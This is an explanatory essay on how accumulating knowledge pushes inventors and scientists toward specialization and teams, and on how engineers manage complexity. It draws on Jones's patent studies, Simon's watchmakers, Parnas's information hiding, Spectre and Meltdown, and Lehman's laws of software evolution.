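Maps of trading links can also help governments prepare. Carvalho and colleagues combined theirs with the Japanese government's earthquake hazard maps to forecast the effect of a major earthquake in the Tokai region, a manufacturing center. They estimated a more than 50 percent chance over 30 years of an earthquake that would lower national growth by 0.48 percentage points, and a more than 10 percent chance of one that would lower it by up to 2.17 points.

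Carmakers kept depending on Renesas's Naka plant after that dependence was well known. A fire there in 2021 disrupted the plant for months, and a year later Renesas still made about a third of the world's automotive microcontrollers, according to Design Development Today's *Fukushima Earthquake Knocks Out Semiconductor Plants*. When another earthquake stopped the plant in March 2022, Renesas expected to return to full capacity within about a week, according to Evertiq's *Renesas looks to return to normal following earthquake*. Its preparations may have helped, but this earthquake was also much weaker than the one in 2011.

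## Why inventors and scientists specialize more than they did

A carmaker can buy a microcontroller without knowing how to make one, but someone who wants to design a better one has to learn much of what earlier designers found out. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that this task, which he called the burden of knowledge, may grow as knowledge accumulates. Newcomers can respond by studying longer, learning a narrower field, or both. People with narrower knowledge can do less alone, so they need teams.

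One of Jones's examples is the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip. No one person understood all of it, even while its inventors were still working on it. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world did, an engineer named Federico Faggin.

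### Choosing how much to learn

In Jones's model, each field has a body of knowledge, and a team can carry out a new idea only if its members together have all of that knowledge. Each person entering the field chooses what share to learn. A larger share brings more ideas, because the person has more to combine, but it takes more effort to learn. The team's size is one divided by the share each member knows, rounded up.

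Suppose that a field would take ten years to learn in full and that each newcomer studies for five. Everyone then knows half of it, and two people can carry out an idea. A generation later there is twice as much to know, so learning everything would take twenty years. A newcomer who studies for eight years learns 40 percent of the field. One divided by 0.4 is 2.5, so she needs a team of three. She has studied three years longer than her predecessors did, but she knows a smaller share of the field and depends on more colleagues. (Jones's model treats education as an expense, but he reports that a version that also counts the time it takes makes the same predictions.)

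In this model, people specialize more only when knowledge grows faster than the amount of study they are willing to do. If the newcomer had studied for ten years, she would still have known half the field.

The model predicts that people will study for about as long in every field, even where there is more to learn, because they also choose which field to enter. If designing airplanes takes more learning than designing amusement devices, fewer people go into airplane design, and those who do have fewer rivals working on the same ideas. People shift between the fields until both careers offer the same expected income. In the model, innovators always spend the same fraction of their lifetime income on education, so equal incomes mean equal education. Airplane designers cope with the extra learning by specializing more narrowly and working in larger teams. If everyone studies for five years,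 a field that takes twenty years to learn needs a team of four.

### Patents and birthdays

Jones compared these predictions with 2.9 million US patents issued between 1963 and 1999. Those issued from 1975 onward give inventors' names but not their ages, so he had a program look up names and zip codes on AnyBirthday.com, a website that drew on public records. The program found birth dates for 56,281 people.

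| What Jones wanted to know | What he measured | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Inventors named on each patent | Rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s |
| Length of preparation | Age at first patent | Rose by 0.66 years per decade |
| Specialization | How often solo inventors changed technical field between one patent and the next | Fell by about 6% per decade |

He measured specialization only among solo inventors because a specialist with the right partners can patent something in a new field without learning it.

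Team size rose in all 36 of the technical categories that Jones examined, and changes of field became less common in 34. The evidence on age is thinner. To avoid mistaking experienced inventors for beginners, he counted only people who first appeared in the records after 1985 and were between 25 and 35 at the time, which left 6,541. They were not a random sample. Patents gave a zip code only when the inventor had not yet signed the rights over to an employer or anyone else, so people who had at some point worked independently were overrepresented. The age trend still held when Jones accounted for who owned the patents.

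Jones also compared fields. Drug patents named 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind an invention, he counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventions with more patents behind them had larger teams, and solo inventors who made them were less likely to change fields afterwards.

The age at first invention, however, hardly varied. It averaged about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, whether people invented furniture or nuclear equipment. Jones's model predicts this uniformity, though it fits poorly with the simpler idea that people with more to learn start later. Some of the uniformity also comes from his method. He averaged only people whose first patent came between the ages of 23 and 33, which left little room for fields to differ. When he used ages 25 to 35 instead, the overall average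 rose from 29.3 to 31.0. Fields looked just as similar, but the new window was no wider. If inventors in some fields often began at 40, these averages would not show it.

### Nobel laureates and great inventors

The most successful innovators also came to make their main contributions later in life. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2005) studied 544 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, and 286 inventors listed in almanacs of technology. Their average age when they did the work, not when they received a prize for it, rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

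Some of that rise could have come from an aging population, because a society with more 50-year-old scientists will get more discoveries from 50-year-olds. To account for this, Jones combined the records of 294 American-born achievers with census data on the ages of Americans. He estimated that great innovators typically began contributing at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. He found no sign that they had become more productive after early middle age to make up for the later start. When he used 738 achievers from all countries, the estimated delay was only about five years, so its size is uncertain.

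Jones used athletes as a comparison because their sports do not require each generation to learn more. Baseball's most valuable players and the people who broke track and field world records had not gotten older. But athletes peak so young that an aging population would barely affect these ages, so the census comparison is the better test.

Longer formal education explains part of the delay. The age at which laureates received their highest degree rose by about four years over a century. Jones suggests that postdoctoral posts and on-the-job training may account for some of the rest.

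### Mathematics from behind the Iron Curtain

Over the same decades as these trends, travel and communication became cheaper, laboratory equipment became more expensive, and universities changed how they hired. The effect of knowledge would be easier to isolate in a field where the amount to learn suddenly increased while everything else stayed the same. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, found something close to this in the collapse of the Soviet Union.

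Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted their travel and their publishing abroad, and few foreigners read Russian. Around 1990 their work became widely available. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, told the *New York Times* that year about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

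Soviet mathematicians had been much stronger in some subfields than in others. Agrawal and colleagues compared the three in which they had been strongest (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the three in which they had been weakest. They left out every paper with a Soviet author, because Soviet mathematicians had also become free to collaborate with foreigners.

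In the strong Soviet subfields, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the twenty years before 1990 to 1.78 in the twenty years after, while in the weak ones it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After adjusting for differences between subfields and years, the economists estimated that teams grew by an extra 8 percent where more Soviet knowledge arrived. Cheaper communication cannot easily explain this, because email did not reach researchers in integral equations before those in geometry. Expensive equipment is an even less likely cause in pure mathematics.

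Mathematicians in the strong Soviet subfields also became more specialized. The number of topics they had published on in the previous five years fell by about 7 percent more than it did elsewhere. When the economists followed the same individuals over time, the extra fall was only about 1 percent, so most of the change came from differences between the people publishing before and after 1990. This is consistent with newcomers choosing narrower fields than their elders had.

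Another possible cause is competition for jobs. Many Soviet mathematicians moved to American and European universities, and mathematicians already there may have teamed up to publish more and compete with them. To test this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at papers in Japanese journals, because they knew of no Soviet mathematicians who had moved to Japan, and found an extra increase of about 7 percent there too. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), adds that the effect did not depend on how many Soviet scholars lived nearby. The researchers still could not rule out competition entirely, because mathematicians look for jobs around the world.

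The result is less certain than the comparison of extremes suggests. The extra growth fell to about 4 percent when the economists compared the ten strongest Soviet subfields with all the others. When they used a full ranking of 33 subfields, it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The extra growth also took about eight years to become statistically significant. By their rough calculation, new knowledge accounted for 24 percent of the growth of teams in the strong Soviet subfields. They warn that people may absorb a gradual increase in knowledge more easily than a sudden one, and that new knowledge may account for a smaller share of team growth in sciences that depend on large machines.

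### A proof that few people know

The proof of the classification theorem for finite simple groups is so long that its survival depends on a few specialists. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s, in several hundred articles totaling more than 10,000 pages.

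Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part, on quasithin groups, turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totaling more than a thousand pages. In the meantime, other mathematicians had been using the theorem, trusting the experts as Hardwig recommends, although no expert yet had a complete proof of that part.

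Probably only a handful of people know the proof well as a whole, and many of those who wrote it have retired or died. If nobody takes their place, the understanding they share among them could be lost, even though every article would still be in the libraries. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a simpler version in one series of books, which they expected to run to about 5,000 pages. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. By 2023 Lyons, Solomon and newer collaborators had brought the series to ten volumes. The new version should roughly halve what a newcomer has to read, but reading 5,000 pages would still take a lot of time that a mathematician could spend proving something new.

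### Other reasons to study longer and know less

A discovery can reduce what students must learn much more than rewriting existing material can. Astronomers once had to master Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles, but after Kepler a student could learn about ellipses instead. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, an earlier version of his patent paper, Jones (2005) did not assume that new ideas always add to what people must learn. He thought a scientific revolution might help later students because it could spare them a lot of study.

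The evidence suggests that such savings did not keep pace with new knowledge between 1975 and 1999. Jones's best argument is that inventors spent longer preparing but their expertise narrowed. If there had been less to learn, the extra preparation should have made them broader, but solo inventors changed fields less often.

People might also study longer because employers and funders demand more credentials. Young researchers may need a longer record to win a grant, or may lose years to teaching. Jones replies that economists who won the Nobel Prize also came to finish their doctorates and do their best work at older ages, although economists seldom need large grants. The patent trends also appeared among inventors whose patents belonged to companies and governments. This makes a cause specific to university funding less likely, but companies can ask for unnecessary degrees too.

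Jones shows that a rise in the value of education does not by itself explain why people study longer. If everything an innovator knows becomes twice as useful, another year of study is worth twice as much, but so is the year of work she gives up for it.

Several causes may also have acted together. Credential requirements could have delayed careers, competition could have pushed people into narrow specialties, and cheaper communication could have enlarged teams. Jones concedes that each piece of evidence has other possible explanations, but prefers his own because it accounts for all the evidence. The Soviet case supports his explanation for teams and specialization, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether mathematicians started their careers later.

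Jones also proposed that the burden of knowledge helps explain why productivity growth did not speed up during the twentieth century, even though the number of researchers rose enormously. This is harder to establish, because researchers may have found the easiest ideas first, which in his model would slow growth in much the same way. Growth figures alone are not enough to tell which is responsible.

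### AI and the range of research

AI could lighten the burden by doing work that would otherwise require a scientist to have years of training or a specialist colleague. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes, so a biologist can often get a usable structure without learning the laboratory methods for finding one.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. The accepted version covers papers from 1980 to 2025. Teams that used AI had 19 percent fewer members than those that did not. Junior scientists who used it took an expected 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

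A lighter burden of knowledge could explain the smaller teams and earlier independence, but most of the difference in team size was in junior scientists. Teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior and 3.58 established scientists, compared with 2.89 and 4.01 on teams without it. AI may therefore have replaced assistants more than it replaced experts in other subjects. The scientists who took up AI may also have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with. Hao and colleagues found that AI users still published more and received more citations than others at a similar point early in their careers, but this comparison does not account for every such difference.

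The same study found that scientists who used AI covered a narrower range of topics as a group. Hao and colleagues used a language model to map papers so that similar ones sat close together, then measured how wide an area different batches covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less area than the others. Scientists using AI seemed to have gathered where data were plentiful, and those who followed up the same work also engaged with one another 22 percent less.

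This narrowing differs from the one Jones measured. Hao and colleagues looked at how many topics a whole body of research covered, rather than how many fields one person could work in. Scientists could each become more versatile with AI and still crowd into the same few problems.

Individual papers may become more original while the field narrows. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and received more citations, though the results depended on how the scientists used it. Research that adapted AI to a particular field's needs did especially well. The study also suggests that experienced researchers may make the best use of AI, because they are better at choosing among possible directions and interpreting results. If so, newcomers would still need years to acquire that judgment.

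Most of this evidence predates chatbots. Hao and colleagues call their results for generative AI preliminary, and many of the AI papers they found used older methods that sort data or recognize images. A chatbot might help more directly, by teaching a chemist enough statistics to manage without a statistician. Researchers could test this by repeating Jones's measurements to see whether people who use chatbots move between fields more often or make their first inventions younger.

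## How engineers divide a machine that no one can hold in mind

Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor could leave Federico Faggin to make their microprocessor. Specialists can build a complicated machine together if someone divides it into modules, which are parts that people can build, use or change without knowing the inside of the others. Engineers connect modules through stated rules, called interfaces. They also arrange much of a computer in abstraction layers. Each layer provides simple operations and hides how the layer below carries them out.

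### From a letter on the screen to a transistor

When someone types the letter *a* into a word processor, the program has to work out where the letter goes in the document, whether the line is now too long, and how to draw an *a* in the chosen font. Its programmers did not have to know how the keyboard works. As the course provider FutureLearn explains, the operating system sends the active program an "event" that identifies the new character.

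The people who write the operating system need to know how keyboards send signals and which program should receive them, but not what that program will do with the letter. They also divide the work among themselves. The Eclectic Light Company's *An A to Z of keys and keyboards* (2022) describes the route on a Mac. The keyboard sends a code to a driver, which is software that handles one kind of device. The driver passes the code to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which acts on a few special keys such as the power button. Other codes normally go on to WindowServer, which puts the windows together on the screen and so has a record of which one is in front. WindowServer translates the code into a character and forwards it to the right program, so the person who writes the driver doesn't need to know anything about windows.

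The lower part of this route has changed a lot since the 1980s. *How do input devices and interrupts work?* gives the traditional account, in which the keyboard interrupts the processor and part of the operating system stores the key's value until a program is ready to read it. In *Is My Understanding of the Keyboard Interrupt Handling Process Correct?*, someone on a forum for driver developers asked whether a similar account was right and learned that it would be mostly correct for an IBM keyboard from 1986. Almost every keyboard is now a USB device, and the interrupts come from a controller that serves all kinds of USB devices. Programmers of word processors did not need to learn about the change for their programs to keep receiving characters.

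The processor runs both the word processor and the operating system as long lists of simple instructions, such as copying a number from memory, comparing two numbers, or jumping to a different instruction if they are equal. People who write compilers, the programs that translate programming languages into these instructions, must know exactly what each instruction does to memory and to the processor's registers, the small stores inside it, but they can mostly ignore the circuits. The full list of instructions and their effects is called the instruction set architecture, and it can outlast many generations of hardware. IBM introduced its System/360 in 1964 as a family of large and small computers that could run the same programs. *Case study*, an article about that design, describes the architecture as still a viable interface after 23 years of technological change.

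A logic designer implements each instruction with gates, small circuits that combine ones and zeros. Suppose the word processor checks whether the new letter is an *a*. Computers usually represent *a* as 1100001 and capital *A* as 1000001. An "exclusive or" gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, so seven of these gates can compare two letters digit by digit. The letters match if every gate outputs 0. The designer must know how long the gates' outputs take to settle, but does not need to know that the numbers stand for letters.

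Other engineers build the gates from transistors, which act as electrically controlled switches. The simplest gate, an inverter, turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and usually has two transistors. One connects the output to the power supply when the input voltage is low, and the other connects the output to ground when the input voltage is high. The people who design transistors must understand how silicon conducts and how much current leaks through a switch that is off, but they don't need to know whether the inverter will end up in a laptop or a dishwasher.

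When someone types into a distant computer over the internet, each letter passes through at least eight processors, starting with a small one inside the keyboard, according to nazquadri.dev's *What Happens When You Press a Key*.

### Two watchmakers

The American social scientist Herbert Simon argued generally for building things out of stable parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and then joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

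Simon assumed a 1 percent chance of interruption each time either man adds a part. He multiplied three ratios to estimate how much longer Tempus would take.

1. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), whereas Tempus has to complete one. This gives 1/111.
2. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average and costs Hora about 5. This gives 20.
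3. Tempus completes about 44 of every million watches he starts, whereas Hora completes about nine of every ten assemblies. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each one he completes.

The product is roughly 4,000, so on Simon's estimate Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

An exact calculation gives about half that. Count every try at adding a part as one step, including the tries that an interruption ruins. Let p be the chance of an interruption, q = 1 − p the chance of adding a part successfully, and E(n) the expected number of steps needed to join n parts. To join n parts, a watchmaker first has to join n − 1 of them, then take one more step, and with probability p start all over again:

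E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p·E(n)

Since joining no parts takes no steps, the solution is:

E(n) = (1 − q^n)/(p·q^n)

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps to join 1,000 parts. Hora needs about 10.57 steps for each assembly of ten, or 1,174 for all 111. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. If each step takes a minute, Hora finishes a watch in about 20 hours, while Tempus needs more than four years of nonstop work.

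Simon's figure is too high mainly because of his second ratio, which compares the work each man loses when the phone rings. About nine in ten of Hora's attempts are never interrupted and take all ten steps, so his average attempt lasts about 9.6 steps, not 5. Tempus's attempts are only about ten times as long as Hora's.

The advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption were one in a thousand, Tempus would need only about one and a half times as many steps as Hora. Hora would presumably also need some way to hold each subassembly together, and the story leaves out the work that would take.

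### Strong connections inside, weak ones between

The watchmakers show why stable parts make a thing faster to build. Simon explained why such parts also make it easier to understand by considering how strongly they affect one another. The pieces inside one of Hora's subassemblies have to fit together closely, but a finished subassembly might touch the rest of the watch at only a few points. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the pieces within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another.

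He illustrated this with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, each room has nearly the same temperature throughout, though the rooms may still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

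Over a few hours, then, someone can predict what will happen in one room while nearly ignoring the others. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer in each room is enough. Similarly, an engineer working on one part of a nearly decomposable machine can treat the other parts as simple objects with a few known effects.

Engineers can also look for faults one part at a time. Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. Programmers who can test each module separately have a similar advantage over those who can only test the whole program at once.

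Simon did not claim that every complex system can be divided like this. He suggested that any important systems that lack this structure may largely escape our understanding, because no one could remember or calculate so many interactions. Finance may be one such system when the same event can damage many institutions at once. Simon also left open how far people understand the world because it has this structure, and how far they notice only the parts that have it.

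His examples came mostly from biology, physics and society, but MIT taught the paper in its course on computer system engineering. The first question for students in Saltzer (1996), *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, is why the course includes the paper. One answer is that programmers need the idea even more than watchmakers do, because nothing about a program's physical form shows them where to divide it.

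### Two ways to divide the same program

The computer scientist David Parnas addressed that choice in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He compared two ways to divide a program that makes an index from lines of text, such as titles. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end. From "Science as a Vocation" it makes "as a Vocation Science", "a Vocation Science as" and "Vocation Science as a". It then lists every version of every line alphabetically, so readers can find a title under any of its words.

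The first division followed the order of the work. One module read the lines, a second made the shifted versions, a third sorted them and a fourth printed them, while a fifth controlled the other four. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program roughly this way. But each module used tables that earlier ones had left in memory, so all their authors had to know exactly how those tables were laid out.

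In the second division, a separate module stored the lines. Other modules could retrieve, say, the third character of the second word of line five without any information about where or how it was stored. The shifting module worked the same way. It could prepare the shifted lines in advance or compute each character when needed, and the other modules would get the same result.

Parnas then listed five decisions that programmers might later want to change, and worked out which modules they would have to rewrite.

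| Decision that might change | Rewriting if divided by steps | Rewriting if divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | Shifting, sorting and output | Shifting |
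| Sorting the whole list before printing | Sorting and output | Sorting |

Parnas's rule, which he called information hiding, was that each module should hide a design decision from the others, especially one that is likely to change. Hiding decisions also affects how much a programmer has to understand. To follow the output module in the first version, a programmer must know something about how the input, shifting and sorting modules work. Parnas wrote that people could understand the first version only as a whole. He thought the second version did not have this problem, but called that a subjective judgment.

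Parnas also pointed out that the two versions could be identical once assembled to run on a computer. The divisions exist for the people who write, read and change the program, and the computer does not need them. He defined a module as an assignment of responsibility.

The second version could run much more slowly because it would constantly switch from one module to another. Parnas proposed that programmers write the modules separately and use a tool to merge them into efficient code. Compilers now often do this merging.

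Deciding what to hide is also difficult. Parnas admitted that in the second version he had mistakenly specified the order in which the shifting module would list its lines. Other modules did not need that order, and requiring it ruled out a design that produced the lines already sorted. He had revealed too much even in a program that, by his estimate, a good programmer could write in a week or two.

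The comparison uses one small example, and Parnas chose the five changes himself. It shows convincingly that those changes are easier to make under the second division, but not that programmers can usually predict which decisions will change. An unexpected request may still affect every module, which is one reason large programs can become harder to change as they age.

### When the layer below shows through

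Information hiding lets a programmer ignore how another module works only as long as the hidden details don't affect the programmer's own work. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on his website Joel on Software, that those details eventually do matter. His law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

His main example was TCP, a set of rules that computers use to send data reliably over the internet. TCP relies on a simpler set of rules, IP, under which pieces of a message may get lost or arrive in the wrong order. Software that follows TCP checks what has arrived, requests missing pieces again and puts everything in order, so a programmer can treat the connection as reliable. But if the cable is cut, repeating the request won't help, and if the network is overloaded, the message may arrive very slowly.

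Databases have a similar problem. A programmer who uses the database language SQL describes the desired information, and the database software works out how to find it. Spolsky noted that one request can run thousands of times slower than another with the same meaning. A programmer who writes the slow one has to study how the database carried it out, which SQL was supposed to make unnecessary.

Spolsky concluded that abstractions save people time working but not time learning. In his later book *Joel on Software*, he recalled that a single volume by Peter Norton had once contained everything about programming the IBM PC. Programmers had since built layers of abstraction to make the work easier, yet great programmers had to know more and more. This resembles Jones's burden of knowledge, except that here the tools meant to lighten the burden add to it.

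Spolsky's examples support a narrower conclusion than his. They mostly concern failures and unusual slowness, and a team can cope with those if one member understands the database and the others know whom to ask. In some of the examples, the programmer relied on something the interface never guaranteed. TCP does not guarantee delivery over a severed cable, and SQL specifies which information the programmer will get, not how fast. This can be more dangerous than relying on a guarantee that fails, because the people responsible for the layer below may not know that anyone is relying on the unstated behavior.

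### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws of this kind in the processors of most computers and phones. An instruction set defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) points out that it traditionally does not specify how long the instruction takes. Hardware designers can therefore use any faster method, as long as the results are the same as if the processor had run the instructions one after another.

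*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a simple processor that takes 32 clock cycles to perform a division, but only one if the divisor is 0 or 1. The processor obeys its instruction set, but anyone who can time the division learns something about the divisor, even if the program never reveals it.

Fast processors also save time by working ahead. Fetching a number from main memory can take several hundred cycles, and the program's next step may depend on that number. Instead of waiting, the processor guesses the next step and starts on it. This saves time if the guess is right, and if it's wrong, the processor discards the results and restores its registers. According to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), people had assumed that wrong guesses didn't affect security, because the processor undid them.

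Work that the processor discarded could still leave traces in the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. These traces did not change any result that the instruction set described, but they could depend on data that was supposed to stay secret and affect how long later operations took.

Operating systems are supposed to stop one program from reading another's memory, and web browsers are supposed to stop a website's code from reading data elsewhere in the browser. The people who wrote this software relied on the processor to leave no trace of work it discarded. Kocher and colleagues showed that processors from Intel and AMD, and phone chips based on ARM designs, did leave traces. They reported that billions of devices used processors with the vulnerable features.

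They called their flaw Spectre. Meltdown, a related flaw that they described as specific to Intel, undermined the barrier between ordinary programs and the operating system's memory. With Meltdown, work that the processor did ahead of time could bypass memory protection before being discarded. Companies had widely applied a software patch against Meltdown, but it did not protect against Spectre.

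Much of the knowledge needed to foresee the problem already existed. Researchers had known since the late 1990s that side effects such as power consumption could reveal secrets, and they later showed that caches could too. Chip designers knew that their processors worked ahead. But someone had to consider these facts together to see the danger. After reporting their results, Kocher and colleagues learned that a team at Google had independently found some of them. The chips computed the right answers and the operating systems could be free of ordinary bugs, so checking each layer against its stated rules would not have revealed the flaw.

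### A fuller description of the processor

Kocher and colleagues thought a sound solution would require new processor designs and changes to instruction sets, so that hardware and software engineers would agree on what a processor may reveal. Without that agreement, a programmer who wants to protect a secret has to study how the processor works internally. Reineke notes that manufacturers do not publish enough detail for this, and that a program may be safe on one processor but not on another. A future chip could also introduce a new leak without violating the instruction set.

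Reineke and other researchers are working on "leakage contracts", which add the missing information to the interface. A simple contract might state that every multiplication may reveal the second number and every memory access may reveal the address. Programmers must then keep secrets out of those two places, and hardware designers must ensure that the processor reveals nothing else. Each group can still ignore most of the other's work.

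Lau and colleagues designed a small processor that works ahead and used a computer-checked proof to show that it keeps such a contract. If a program also follows the rules, the proof rules out leaks through the processor's cycle-by-cycle timing, including undiscovered ones. But the processor has a minimal set of instructions and runs only one sequence at a time. The proof does not cover leaks through power consumption or attackers who can physically handle the machine. Commercial processors are far more complicated, and Lau and colleagues say researchers still find new attacks on them after years of fixes.

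A contract also protects people only if their hardware meets its terms. HACL*, an encryption library with formal proofs of security, assumes that multiplying whole numbers always takes the same time. Lau and colleagues point out that this is false on some processors. Even if the proofs are correct, they do not apply to those machines.

Nobody has to understand a whole computer if it is divided into good modules whose interfaces describe everything that matters to the people who rely on them. The instruction set described everything that mattered to someone who only wanted the right answer, but someone who needed to keep the calculation secret also had to know about timing. A processor designer cannot decide alone what an interface should include, because that depends on what other people will use the processor for.

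## Why large programs grow harder to understand

The instruction set of IBM's System/360 was still usable after 23 years, but programmers never stopped changing OS/360, the operating system IBM supplied for those computers. The evidence suggests that the changes became harder over time, even though code doesn't wear out and people usually get better at a job they repeat. Meir Lehman studied IBM's programming methods in 1968, and he and his colleague Laszlo Belady later gathered figures on successive releases of OS/360.

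### OS/360, release by release

The system grew by an average of about 200 modules per release, according to Belady and Lehman's *A model of large program development* (1976). *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, also by Belady and Lehman, reports that IBM's release 21, six and a half years after the first, had 6,300 modules and 3.46 million statements, including comments.

They also counted the modules that programmers "handled", or worked on, while preparing each release. In a well-structured program a change stays in one place, so they used the share of modules handled as a rough measure of complexity. It varied a lot from release to release, but this curve fitted the trend:

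C = 0.14 + 0.0012R²

C is the share handled, and R is the release's place in their sequence, not IBM's release number. The curve gives 14 percent for the first release in the sequence and 67 percent for the twenty-first.

Programmers working on OS/360 handled about 11 modules a day throughout, even though their tools, methods and team size changed. The fitted trends suggest that they handled about 300 of the system's roughly 1,760 modules for the fifth release, which would take 27 days at that rate. For the twentieth, they handled about 2,950 of roughly 4,760, which would take 268 days. By the same trends, both releases added about 200 modules, but the later one took about ten times as much handling.

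Belady and Lehman admitted that the share of the system that programmers handled was an inadequate measure, because it depends on both how tangled a program is and how much people decide to change. IBM may have asked for more extensive changes in later releases, which would have raised the share even in a tidy program. But Belady and Lehman also found that programmers handled a larger share when they worked faster. The two researchers took this as a sign that hurried teams removed the symptoms of faults and left the causes, and people who had worked on the project agreed.

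OS/360 also seemed to have a limit on how much it could grow in a single release. Three releases each added more than about 400 modules. IBM had to follow one with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two ran late and performed disappointingly, and after one of these IBM split OS/360 into at least two systems.

### Lehman's laws

Lehman turned these observations into general laws about programs that support real-world activities, such as running a payroll. Three of these laws matter most here.

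- Continuing change: people must keep adapting a program that is in use, or it will serve them less and less well.
- Continuing growth: they must also keep adding functions if users are to stay satisfied.
- Increasing complexity: as people change a program it becomes more complex, unless someone does extra work to prevent this.

*Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) lists five more laws. A program's growth is uneven but regulates itself. The team's average rate of work stays the same over the program's life. The average growth per release also stays the same, because developers and users can absorb only so much new material before they lose their mastery of the system. Quality seems to decline unless people rigorously maintain the program. Developers, managers and users all react to one another, so changing one part of the process may do little to improve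 the whole.

Changing a program tends to make it more complex, partly because fixing a fault means redesigning something, whereas a mechanic can restore a machine by replacing a worn part with an identical one. The programmer is usually in a hurry and picks the smallest change that works. Each change can be sensible on its own, but Belady and Lehman pointed out that a long series of unconnected changes gradually destroys the program's original structure.

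The programmer must also know how changing one small detail will affect everything else, but nobody knows a large program that well. Belady and Lehman defined a large program as one that reflects so many different interests and activities that one person cannot grasp it. The people working on it therefore depend on documents, but managers tend to cut documentation first when a project runs late. Managers also give repairs to newcomers as a way to learn the system, although good repairs need the widest knowledge of it. The people who have that knowledge have often moved on to newer work or into management. As a result, people who understand less make worse changes, which make the program harder for the next person to understand.

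Faults can become harder to repair even if their number stays the same. In a simple model by Belady and Lehman, each round of repairs leaves some old faults in place and introduces some new ones. The next round does the same to both groups, so the number of groups with different histories doubles each time, reaching 64 by the seventh stage. To fix a fault properly, a programmer may have to work out which earlier repair caused it.

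Growth makes all of this worse because it adds possible connections faster than it adds modules. If any module may rely on any other, ten modules have 90 possible dependencies and a hundred have 9,900. Władysław Turski, a Polish computer scientist who worked with Lehman, proposed that the growth of a program slows accordingly:

S(i) = S(i − 1) + E/S(i − 1)²

S(i) is the size at release i, and E is the effort that goes into each release, assumed to be constant. When a program doubles in size, it grows only a quarter as much per release. Over the long run, size increases with the cube root of the number of releases, so doubling the size takes about eight times as many releases.

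### Forty-three million lines of Linux

The Linux kernel's growth has not slowed down like this. Godfrey and Tu studied 96 versions from its first six years of official releases (*Evolution in Open Source Software*), and Webster (2008) reported a later milestone in *Kernel Log*. Leemhuis then reported that the kernel had passed 40 million lines (*Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*), and the blogger sk counted 43 million in a test version of release 7.2 (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*).

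| Date | Lines, including comments and blanks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 1994 | 165,000 | Godfrey and Tu |
| January 2000 | 2.2 million | Godfrey and Tu |
| October 2008 | Over 10 million | Webster |
| Mid-2015 | 20 million | Leemhuis |
| January 2025 | 40 million | Leemhuis |
| June 2026 | 43.2 million | sk |

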